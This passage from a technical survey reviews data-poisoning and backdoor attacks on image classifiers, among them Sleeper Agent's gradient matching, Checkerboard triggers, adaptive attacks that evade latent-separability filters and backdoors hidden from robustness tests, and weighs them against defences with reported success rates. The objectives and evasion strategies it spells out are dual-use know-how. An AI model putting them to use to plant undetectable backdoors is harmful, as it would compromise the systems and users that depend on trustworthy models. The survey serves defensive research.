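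If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the new network computes different representations, in which the poisoned bee no longer resembles a lighter with a square. The network can recognise the slightly noisy bee by its wings and stripes. *Sleeper Agent* tested Saha's attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch and found an average success rate of 4.09%.

Success rates also vary a good deal between studies that freeze the network. On CIFAR-10, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, measured 55.59% for Saha's attack with 5% of the data poisoned. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, measured only 7%, even though the attacker knew the network. *Sleeper Agent* describes Saha's attack as effective only on hand-selected pairs of classes, but Saha and colleagues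 found that it worked about as well on random pairs.

### Matching gradients to reach networks trained from scratch

Sleeper Agent doesn't need the poisoned image and the triggered image to look alike inside the victim's network. It needs them to have the same effect on training. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss the attacker would like to reduce, which is the average loss on triggered source images labelled with the target class. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the victim's loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker alters the poisoned images to minimise

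$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the poison then changes the attacker's loss as follows:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}})\;\approx\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} .$$

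As long as the gradients point in roughly the same direction, each step that trains the network to recognise the poisoned bees also makes it more likely to mistake triggered lighters for bees.

The attacker can't compute these gradients on the victim's network, so he uses a stand-in that he trains himself. If he trains it only on clean data, its gradients soon stop matching those of the victim's network, which learns from poisoned data. He therefore retrains the stand-in on the current poisoned data four times while making the poison. He also chooses to alter the images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most. With neither technique, the attack succeeded 33.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Retraining alone raised this to 59.42%, selecting images this way alone raised it to 63.49%, and using both raised it to 85.27%.

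The 85.27% success rate is for a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 1% of the training images altered by up to 16/255 and a trigger of 8 by 8 pixels. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the attack succeeded 24.71% of the time. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting parameters. When the researchers made the poison on one ResNet-18 and used it against other architectures, the success rate fell to about 30%. Making the poison on a mix of models that excluded the victim's architecture raised it to 53.60%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered.

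The researchers tested the CIFAR-10 attack against a range of defences. The table gives results in per cent:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27 | 92.31 |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.27 | 92.31 |
| Mixup (training on blends of images) | 69.75 | 91.32 |
| STRIP (rejecting suspicious test inputs) | 62.68 | 92.23 |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 rounds of unlearning | 59.51 | 64.55 |
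| Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 52.83 | 88.63 |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17 | 89.94 |
| Pruning sensitive neurons, medium threshold | 27.87 | 71.75 |
| Activation clustering | 15.17 | 72.38 |
| Training with clipped, noisy gradients | 13.14 | 70.00 |

Neural Cleanse never flagged the target class. The defences that cut success below 30% cost about 20 points of accuracy or more.

The adversarial training result is direct evidence that a hidden trigger can work on a model trained to resist adversarial examples, although the budget of 4/255 is half the usual 8/255. Gao and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack nearly always failed at 8/255, but it was weaker to begin with, so the two results don't show how well Sleeper Agent would work at that budget.

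The defence may also look better than it is, because the researchers do not describe adapting the attack to adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues found that a poisoner can overcome adversarial training that uses small perturbations by adding adversarial noise to the images while making the poison. This helped only when the limit on the training perturbations was smaller than the limit on the poison. The Sleeper Agent test met this condition, since the poison could change each pixel four times as much as the training perturbations could.

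### Why a robust feature extractor should hinder matching

Feature matching exploits a weakness that adversarial training is meant to remove. It needs small pixel changes to cause large changes in the representation. Let $K$ be the most that a representation can move per brightness level of the budget. Since $z$ is within $\epsilon$ levels of the clean bee picture $t$,

$$\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|\;\ge\;\|f(t)-f(\tilde{s})\|-K\epsilon .$$

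Suppose, using invented numbers, that the representations of the bee and the triggered lighter are 20 units apart, and the attacker can change the bee image by up to 16 levels. In an ordinary network, each level might move the representation by up to 2 units, so the attacker can move it up to 32 units, more than enough to close the gap. In a robust network, each level might move it by only 0.25 units. The poison then gets at most 4 units closer and stays at least 16 units from the triggered lighter. It still lies among the bees, and training on it teaches the last layer little about the square.

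Saha and colleagues' results suggest that their attack needs only a small perturbation budget against ordinary networks. Accuracy on triggered images was 46.0% with a budget of 8 levels and 42.2% with 32, so quadrupling the budget made little difference. Sleeper Agent depends much more on the budget, with its success rate falling from 85.27% at 16 levels to 37.32% at 8.

The attack in the example depends on how far the attacker can move the representation relative to the distance between the classes. If adversarial training also pulled the classes closer together, from 20 units to 4, the attacker could close the gap again. But the two representations can't become identical if the network's original classifier labels the picture a bee under every change within $\epsilon$ and labels the triggered lighter a lighter, because identical representations would get the same label. Training at 8/255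 doesn't guarantee this for poison that changes pixels by 16 levels, or for classes the network wasn't trained on, which are a common reason to fine-tune a pretrained network.

The argument applies only to the poison. The trigger is a 900-pixel patch added at test time, in any colours the attacker chooses. It far exceeds any ordinary pixel budget and can move the representation of a lighter a long way, even in a robust network. Saha and colleagues chose their patches at random, but an attacker could design one that moves the representations of lighters towards those of bees, which would shorten the distance the poison has to cover.

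No one appears to have published a test of Saha's attack on a feature extractor with standard adversarial training. The closest evidence comes from Geiping and colleagues, who tested Bullseye Polytope, a feature-matching attack that makes a model misclassify one particular image. They retrained only the last layer, and the attacker knew the defended network exactly. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. With adversarial training at 8/255, it succeeded in one of 20, but clean accuracy fell from 91.97% to 77.80%. These results support the argument about poison, but Bullseye Polytope uses no trigger patch, so they don't test how much one could help the attacker.

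### Training on simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues looked for a defence with a lower cost in accuracy. Standard adversarial training alters an image so that the model gets that same image wrong. Their method alters some images so that training on them would make the model get *other* images wrong, which is what a poisoner does. For each batch of training data, it

1. splits the images at random into a large group that will play the poison and a small group that will play the attacker's targets;
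2. picks a false label for the targets and runs a short poisoning attack, which slightly alters the first group to push the model towards that label;
3. trains the model on both groups with their true labels.

The defender doesn't know the real trigger, so for hidden-trigger attacks the method uses random patches in its place. Unlike a real attacker, the defender can attack the actual model at its current stage of training rather than a surrogate.

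They tested only one hidden-trigger attack, Saha's, and only with the last layer retrained. It succeeded 55.59% of the time without the defence, 24.78% when the defence simulated Saha's own attack, and 3.32% when the defence simulated gradient matching, a stronger attack. Neither version of the defence reduced accuracy, which was 86.07% without it, 86.44% with the first version and 87.94% with the second.

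The defence had greater drawbacks for networks trained from scratch. Against a gradient-matching attack on a single image, it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to zero, but accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32% and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. Geiping and colleagues didn't test the defence against Sleeper Agent, which applies gradient matching to triggers.

They considered attackers who know the defence. The best strategy they found was for the attacker to train a stand-in network with the same defence and settings. When the network was pretrained, they gave the attacker the defended network itself, so he didn't need a stand-in. They also tried running the defence inside the attacker's search for poison, but this made the search harder and the attack weaker. All of these attackers kept the original objectives, so the results don't rule out that a new objective designed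 to defeat the defence would work.

A network trained this way keeps some of its protection after a developer releases it. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials when the next user retrained the last layer on poisoned data without any defence, and in 10% when the defence was also active during retraining. This is encouraging for people who fine-tune downloaded models, but Geiping and colleagues report no such test for a hidden trigger.

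They also adapted the method to visible patches, which do appear in the training data. The attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels. The attack succeeded 69.89% of the time with a patch of random noise and 79.68% with a small Firefox logo. Training with random noise patches lowered these rates to 29.77% and 66.06%, so it helped mainly against the trigger it resembled. Training with patches taken from other photographs lowered both to about 26%, and accuracy stayed above 91%.

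The reported results cover poisoning and clean accuracy but not accuracy on adversarial examples, so it isn't clear whether models defended this way are also adversarially robust.

### Disturbing the poison

Feature matching and gradient matching both require precise changes to the images, which a defender can disturb without making the model robust. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) add two kinds of noise to every training image. One is the largest change they can find that leaves the model's prediction about the same, and the other is random noise that changes at every training step. On CIFAR-10, this cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 83.48% to 21.52% and lowered accuracy from 91.56% to 89.76%.

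Liu and colleagues also let the attacker prepare for the defence by adding similar noise while making the poison. Success against the defended model rose from 21.52% to about 31% (with a standard error of about 9 points). They conclude that adaptive attacks can't succeed, but the test is too small to tell whether the increase was chance, and even 21.52% is high for a backdoor that the defence is supposed to have broken.

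In their comparison, the single-image gradient-matching attack succeeded in 60% of trials against standard adversarial training, compared with 75% without a defence. The adversarially trained models classified 92.03% of clean images correctly, while Geiping and colleagues' models scored 77.80% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The higher accuracy suggests a very small budget, which would also help explain why adversarial training reduced the attack's success so little.

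Hong and colleagues clean the images before training. They add random noise to the whole training set and remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. A small amount of noise cut the success rate of Saha's attack from 7% to zero and left accuracy almost unchanged, but this is a weak test because the attack rarely worked even without the defense. The method also guarantees that if many models trained on differently noised copies of the data classify a test image the same way, small changes to the training set can't have altered the answer. This guarantee is far too small to cover these attacks. Its certified radius is 0.1 for the total L2 change to the dataset, while changing every pixel value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an L2 change of about 3.5. The evidence that the method works against hidden triggers therefore comes from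 the measured success rates.

### Poison made with robust models

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use a robust model to help carry out their attack, whereas in the attacks described so far such a model is an obstacle. Their attack keeps the labels correct but leaves the trigger in the training data, so it is clean-label without being hidden.

Turner and colleagues make a correctly labelled bird harder to recognise so that a network will rely on a patch added to the picture. They alter the picture to raise an adversarially trained model's loss, then add the patch and keep the label "bird". As with AEGIS, using a robust model means that the alterations add recognisable features, here those of some other class. The victim's network then trains on a picture labelled "bird" that has features of, say, a frog, and the patch becomes the most reliable clue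 to the label.

They limited the change to an L2 length of 300 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the limit used for training in the AEGIS study. All the pictures they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Plain patches on correctly labelled images did much worse. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, they succeeded more than half the time for only one class.

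The researchers also blended images with a generative model to make them harder to recognise, but this worked less well. They suggest that because the blended images are blurry and have few clear features, the network learns to follow the patch only when other clear features are missing. A network trained on adversarially altered images follows the patch even when the image clearly shows something else.

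To make the poison less obvious, they reduced the patch to a faint pattern that changes pixel values by 16 levels and repeated it in all four corners. At test time the attacker can use the pattern at full strength. Wherever the faint version succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version succeeded nearly always.

These victims all had ordinary training, but Zhao and Wressnegger tested the same attack, under the name CLB, on adversarially trained models, and it nearly always worked. The evidence that it works against robust victims is therefore much stronger than for any hidden-trigger attack, but it relies on showing the patch during training. When *Sleeper Agent* limited the attack's changes, including the patch, to 16/255, the attack succeeded only 3.66% of the time, even on ordinary networks.

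### Checkerboard and other faint clean-label triggers

Recent clean-label work has made faint triggers far more efficient. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no stand-in model and no search. The trigger makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and slightly darker, forming a very faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. People can't see this trigger, but it isn't hidden in the sense used in this section, because every poisoned image contains it.

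The researchers derive the pattern from the idea that a trigger should stand out from the natural variation between photographs. If $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images, and the trigger adds a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$, their measure of how well it stands out is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Using only this assumption, Yang and colleagues replace the measure with one that rewards large differences between neighbours. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and 1, they maximise

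$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The sum is largest when every value is at its limit and every pixel has the opposite sign to the pixels above, below and beside it, which is a checkerboard.

On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 correctly labelled images with a change of 10/255 gave a success rate of 95.72%, and poisoning a single image gave 74.41%. Under the same limits, Turner's attack and Sleeper Agent both succeeded less than 1% of the time. On 100 classes of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues reached 83.76% with a change of 16/255, but they had to poison 40% of the target class.

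PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector designed for clean-label attacks, flagged 5% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 74% of the clean ones. Strongly blurring the input cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. An attacker who expected the blurring could raise the rate back to between 51% and 71% by using larger squares and 100 poisoned images instead of 20.

None of the main experiments uses an adversarially trained victim, but the linear model of a robust detector predicts that the checkerboard would be too weak at a budget of 8/255. The threshold at that budget is 16 levels, and the checkerboard changes values by 10 levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, so it doesn't exceed the threshold on either. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case search could remove most of the pattern from a poisoned image and add nearly as much of it to images of other classes, so the network would have little reason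 to rely on it. Strengthening the pattern at test time, as Yang and colleagues do, shouldn't help much if the network never learned it. At 4/255 the threshold is only 8 levels, so the checkerboard might survive.

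## Adaptive attacks designed around a known defence

An attacker who enlarges the squares of a checkerboard trigger because he expects the defender to blur the images is making an adaptive attack. Researchers usually test a new defence on older attacks, but good results are weaker evidence than they look because the designers of those attacks had no reason to avoid what the new defence looks for. If ten older attacks all leave a cluster of unusual feature representations, a detector for such clusters will catch all ten, but this doesn't show that every backdoor must leave one.

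*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence is vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Finding backdoored examples without assumptions isn't a well-defined task, because a pattern that goes with one label could be a trigger or a genuine feature of the class. Each defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small.

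Two attacks described earlier were adaptive in this sense. The blind attack's evasion loss hid a backdoor from Neural Cleanse, though only in an ordinary model. The hidden-trigger attack that Gao, Wu and colleagues designed for adversarially trained victims nearly always failed.

### STRIP and its adaptive test

Soremekun and colleagues call adaptive attacks on robust models an open problem, but the paper they cite for adaptive attacks, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is mainly about a defence. It describes a detector that checks each input to a deployed model. The detector blends the incoming image with, say, 100 clean images and compares the model's predictions. For an ordinary 8, the predictions vary with the digit blended in, but if the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the trigger remains visible in the blends and the prediction stays 7.

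STRIP measures this with the average entropy

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. Low entropy means that the model is sure of its answers despite the blending, which is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with one of the triggers tested. A threshold of 0.28, set to reject 1% of clean images, caught all the triggered ones.

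The researchers then tried five backdoor variants that challenge any detector. STRIP coped with transparent triggers, a large trigger, ten triggers with different target classes, and ten triggers with the same target class. The fifth variant, a trigger that works only on chosen classes, succeeded 98.20% of the time on images from seven classes but less than 20% of the time on ships and trucks. Gao, Xu and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against this variant unless the defender already has examples of triggered inputs.

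Only a sixth test targeted STRIP itself. The attacker adds blended images with random labels to the training data, so that the model's predictions on blends become uncertain whether or not the blends contain the trigger. According to *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this makes the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap, but at abnormally high values that would reveal the attack. That paper's own attack instead trains the model so that the two entropy distributions match and no threshold separates them.

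The STRIP experiments all used ordinary models. The work that Soremekun and colleagues cite therefore consists of one attack tailored to one detector and five variants that were not tailored.

### Latent separability

AEGIS relies most on latent separability, the assumption that when a model learns a backdoor, the poisoned and clean training examples of the target class form separate groups of feature representations, while the examples of any other class form a single group. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, also depend on this assumption. All four train a model on the suspect data, look for a second group in each class and discard it. AEGIS applies the same idea to images it generates from the finished model.

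Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirm that the separation appears with a wide range of attacks and offer two explanations. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. To classify a cat with a patch as a horse, the model learns to respond to the patch so strongly that this response dominates the representation. The other is that the model learns two unrelated tasks, recognising horses by their shape and triggered images by the patch, and training doesn't require it to represent the two alike.

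An attacker who controls training can remove the separation directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, train the model against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from a representation whether the image was poisoned. In simplified form, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{D}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned examples, $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The model does well if it classifies as the attacker wants while the discriminator can do no better than guess. Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and of GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, and report that the backdoor bypassed detectors based on representations. They call their method adversarial training, but the adversary in it is the discriminator. None of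 their victims trained on adversarial examples.

### Mixing the groups through poisoned data alone

Qi and colleagues address a harder case, because their attacker can only add images to the training set. As part of the attack, they put the trigger on some images but keep the correct labels. Some cats with the trigger are still labelled "cat", so the model can't rely on the trigger alone. To fit the data, it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which brings the representations of poisoned images closer to those of ordinary ones.

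These correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker puts weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training data and uses the full version only at test time. As an invented example, suppose a picture's own content favours its true class by 5 to 10 points. A partial trigger that adds about 7 points to the target class will change the prediction for some pictures but not others, which matches the mixed labels, while a full trigger that adds 14 points will change it for all of them.

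On CIFAR-10, the attacks used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. The blended version needed another 150 triggered images with correct labels, and the patch version another 300. The table compares them with three ordinary attacks that also used 150 poisoned images. The middle columns give the share of the poison that each filter removed, and the last gives the attack's success after retraining on what SPECTRE left (all in per cent):

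| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Blended picture | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
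| Adaptive patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

Activation clustering and SCAn missed even the ordinary blended trigger at this poisoning rate, so their failure against the adaptive blend is little evidence that the adaptation worked. SPECTRE's result is more informative, because it removed nearly all of the poison with the ordinary blend but almost none with the adaptive one. Accuracy on clean images was 91.6% and 91.5% with the two adaptive attacks, compared with 92.0% without poison.

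Both parts of the method were necessary. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the adaptive blend's poison when the attack did not include the correctly labelled images, and the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time without the weakened, varied triggers.

The adaptive attacks did less well on other datasets. On GTSRB they succeeded 82.2% and 63.1% of the time, and spectral signatures removed 43.0% and 74.4% of the poison. SPECTRE removed none of it, but it also missed the ordinary blended trigger there, so the adaptive design only partly explains this result. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the adaptive attacks succeeded 60.8% and 85.7% of the time, and SPECTRE removed none of their poison, though it removed all the poison of the ordinary attacks.

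The attacker also has to use little poison, because the filters found much more of it when there were 1,000 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10. Even with 150, the researchers could see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used the true labels to find the best dividing line. An attack designed around one assumption can also fail against a defence based on another. For example, unlearning with Neural Cleanse cut the adaptive patch's success to 2.2%.

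### Evasions that the AEGIS researchers foresaw

Qi and colleagues used ordinary training throughout and didn't test AEGIS. Soremekun and colleagues foresaw an attack like Tan and Shokri's. They write that a powerful attacker could train a model so that triggered images produce the same neuron values as clean images do in a clean model. AEGIS might then find no extra cluster. They promise to investigate this but propose no countermeasure.

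They also describe attackers who exploit the assumption that each class has one distribution of data. An attacker could train clean models to form several clusters per class, so that AEGIS raises false alarms. If the customer has no access to the training data, the attacker could stop training at a poor solution in which the backdoored class has only one cluster. Or he could train on part of the data, which might make the backdoor harder to find. They reply that forcing a model into a poor solution should lower its accuracy, which the customer might notice.

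That reply is reasonable for an attacker who spoils the training, but it doesn't cover one who trains the model fully and adds an objective to imitate clean neuron values. Qi and colleagues' attacks lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which suggests that mixing the groups can have little effect on an ordinary model's accuracy. Robust models might have less accuracy to spare, since adversarial training already lowers it.

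AEGIS may still have an advantage over the filters that Qi and colleagues defeated. Those filters are applied to the poisoned training images, in which the trigger is deliberately weak. AEGIS generates images by raising the target class's score as far as it can, so if the trigger contributes to that score, the generated images may contain a stronger trigger than any in the training data. They could then form a separate cluster even if the training images don't. A customer who looks at the generated images might also notice a patch even when the cluster count is normal. Neither possibility has experimental support yet.

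### Whether robust training restores the separation

Adversarial training might undo the mixing, since a patch that survives the training may stand out in the representation. The AEGIS results are consistent with this, as ten of the twelve backdoored models showed an extra cluster in the target class. But those attackers used dirty labels and did not try to hide the cluster.

In contrast, Weng and colleagues found that spectral signatures and activation clustering did no better than random removal against their clean-label patches. So poisoned images don't always stand out in a robust model, even when the attacker isn't trying to hide them. This may be due more to the correct labels than to the adversarial training, because a horse with a patch on it shares many features with other horses.

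With Qi and colleagues' attacks, an adversarially trained model might instead fail to learn the backdoor at all. Zhao and Wressnegger's adversarially trained models mostly ignored an ordinary blended trigger, even with 10% of the images poisoned, and the adaptive blend uses a weaker trigger during training and far less poison. The patch version has a better chance, because even a half-transparent patch can change a pixel by much more than a budget of 8/255 allows. But the contradictory labels might still defeat it. The attacker chooses at random which triggered cats are labelled as cats and which as horses, so the model has to memorise them, and adversarially trained models are worse at memorising such exceptions.

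An attacker who controls training has more options. Suppose he wants a triggered cat $\tilde x$ to have the representation of a horse, while the clean cat $x$ keeps that of a cat. If the two groups are a distance $d$ apart and the representation can move by at most $K$ per brightness level, he needs

$$K\,\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\;\ge\;d .$$

With the invented values used earlier for hidden triggers, $d=20$ and $K=0.25$, the trigger must change some pixel by at least 80 levels. A white square in a dark corner meets this condition, but a pattern of 10 levels doesn't. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes that $K$ also holds for changes larger than the training budget, which adversarial training doesn't guarantee. Nothing in the adversarial objective stops the model from placing a boldly patched cat near the horses, because the two images lie far outside each other's neighbourhoods.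 An attacker could therefore probably combine Tan and Shokri's discriminator with adversarial training, but this is conjecture, as their experiments and those of Qi and colleagues don't settle the question.

### A faint backdoor in robust models

*Hiding Needles in a Haystack* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence about another kind of adaptive attack, in which a supplier wants a backdoored model to pass robustness tests. The customer runs standard adversarial attacks on the model and accepts it if they mostly fail, so the defence the attacker has to evade is the search for adversarial examples.

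The supplier attaches a separate component to an existing robust model, leaving the model itself unchanged. The component reacts only to a secret pattern in the image. When it detects the pattern, the combined network gives a wrong answer. Otherwise the network returns the robust model's answer. The pattern stays within the usual pixel budget, but the component has no effect on the gradient when the pattern is absent, so the gradient does not guide a search towards it.

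The researchers used leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The results for one CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 8/255, are typical:

| Test images | Original model, % correct | Backdoored model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under the FAB attack | 67.52 | 67.48 |
| Under the Square attack | 73.76 | 73.68 |
| With the hidden pattern | 91.66 | 0.95 |

Four kinds of adversarial attack never activated the backdoor in any of the models, and neither did 100 million random perturbations. The pattern activated it 99.92% of the time in the model above. The pattern also worked on a robust ImageNet model with a budget of 4/255, where accuracy fell from 51.03% to 3.48%. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly scores similar to those of the clean models, all below its threshold of 2. However, Berta and colleagues note that it isn't designed for a trigger that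 differs from image to image.

Faint dirty-label poison conflicts with adversarial training, and Berta and colleagues' attacker avoids this conflict by building the network from two parts. The resulting network appears robust but isn't, because almost every image has a nearby version that it misclassifies.

The researchers didn't test AEGIS or any other detector based on latent separability. AEGIS would probably detect nothing unusual, because the attack leaves the robust part's feature representations unchanged and AEGIS also uses the gradient to search for images. Inspecting the architecture might reveal the extra component. The researchers leave such inspections aside, but they say the supplier could build a similar component from standard neurons and integrate it fully into the network.

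### Undetectable or hard to remove

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers overrate attackers who only poison data, because they test detection and removal separately. If the attacker adds many poisoned images, the backdoor is hard to remove but easy to detect. If the attacker adds few, the backdoor is hard to detect, but the defender can remove it as a precaution with little loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues' attacks are consistent with the point about detection, since they lost their stealth when the amount of poison grew.

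In Lukas and Kerschbaum's terms, an attack is robust if it survives repair. This has nothing to do with resistance to adversarial examples. They measure a repair by the expected difference

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attack success rate}\big],$$

which is high when the repaired model still works and the trigger doesn't. Their repair method uses a small set of trusted images. It makes the model's representations as different as possible from those of a frozen copy while preserving accuracy on the trusted images, so that any feature the task doesn't need, including the trigger, tends to disappear.

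The method repaired the models for all six attacks, including both of Qi and colleagues', using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by at most 2%. The detector then compares the suspect model with the repaired one. The two share ordinary adversarial weaknesses, so a pattern that works much better on the suspect model is probably a planted trigger.

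The trade-off constrains attackers less if they can edit the model's parameters. Lukas and Kerschbaum confined a backdoor to a small subset of the parameters, and it was harder to detect and remove than one planted by data poisoning. Their main results don't include adversarially trained models. Adversarial training might change the trade-off, because a faint or patterned trigger can then need more poisoned data, which is easier to detect.

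### Newer attacks and defences

Removing the visible cluster doesn't remove every trace of a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found that common stealthy attacks remained vulnerable to defences that examine or prune a model's parameters. They therefore designed Grond to be stealthy in the input, the feature representation and the parameters at once. Grond includes a step that spreads the backdoor over many neurons, and adding this step to other attacks made them harder to remove too. Grond is one of the few attacks in this line of work that have been tested on adversarially trained models, and it mostly still succeeded against them.

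*TED-LaST* (2025) defends against adaptive poisoning attacks. It extends a detector called TED, which records how close an input is, at each layer of a network, to examples of the class that the model finally predicts. If a trigger makes the model classify a cat as a horse, the image tends to start close to the cat examples and end close to the horse examples, so its path is unusual even if its final representation isn't. Adaptive attacks can make this path look more normal, so TED-LaST tracks paths separately for each class and gives more weight to the most informative layers. It reports success against both of Qi and colleagues' attacks and a stronger attack of its own, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and 100 ImageNet classes. The abstract lists the datasets and architectures but doesn't mention adversarially trained models.

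The most recent attacks need very little poison. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, design a faint trigger that moves the representation of any image into the thinly populated region between classes. For two classes whose average representations are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, this region contains the representations $z$ with

$$\Big|\Big\langle z-\tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},\;\mu_1-\mu_2\Big\rangle\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

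which are about equally close to both averages. Few training images lie there, so a handful of poisoned ones can decide which class the region belongs to. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the images, which is five pictures, and the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on three convolutional networks. In a comparison at the same rate, it reached 99.0%, while the next best attack reached 39.1%.

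Two input detectors, Beatrix and IBD-PSC, typically caught less than 10% of the triggered images, although a third, Scale-Up, caught more. Three methods for repairing or retraining the model left the attack's success rate above 85%. The researchers state that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5%, but their results for TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, show drops of 2 to 8 percentage points on the convolutional networks.

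They name adversarial training as a defence the victim might use, but don't include it in their main experiments. It could be effective, because the trigger works partly like an adversarial example. The trigger moves an image to the edge of its class before the poison has any effect, and adversarial training keeps small changes from doing that. The size of the change depends on how strongly the trigger is blended in. At 5%, the weakest setting they tried, it can change a pixel by about 13 levels, not far above the usual budget of 8, and the attack was much less successful. At 20%, where the attack almost always worked, the limit is 51 levels, well outside that budget.

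## Triggers that already occur in ordinary data

An attacker can use an object that already appears in ordinary data, such as a hat or a pair of jeans, as the trigger instead of designing one to blend in. The attacker may still have to train the model to associate the object with the target class, but sometimes the model has already learned this association through ordinary training.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

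Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched models trained on clean data for unplanted weaknesses that work like backdoors, which they call natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a fixed way of changing inputs that makes the model assign most of them to one chosen class, though a person would still see the original class. In one ordinary ImageNet network, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. The planted trigger in a poisoned network they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. They also found that adding the word "tomatoes" changed a language model's classification of 90% of film reviews. Unlike the Ed Wood backdoor, this trigger required no tampering with the training code.

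To find such a trigger, the researchers choose a type of change $g_\theta$ and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,y_t\big)+\lambda k\left(\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right].$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the changed input to the target class $y_t$. The second term penalises large changes, with a weight set by $\lambda$ and $k$. $\Phi$ measures the size of the change, $\beta$ is the limit, and the exponent $b$ is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply near the limit. The function $h$ determines what the search measures. For a patch, this is the number of changed pixels. For a trigger that restyles the whole photograph, like an Instagram filter, it is a set of statistics about the picture's style.

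A natural backdoor counts as valid if its trigger is no larger than a planted trigger of the same type. This makes the two comparable, but a person might no longer see the original class in the altered image. Replacing half the picture with half of a picture from another class worked 99.95% of the time on 20 CIFAR-10 models, which is unsurprising for such a large change. Patches are better evidence of natural backdoors, with an average success rate of 88.31%. Slightly warping the image worked only 31.50% of the time on average, and the researchers conclude that natural backdoors of this type don't exist.

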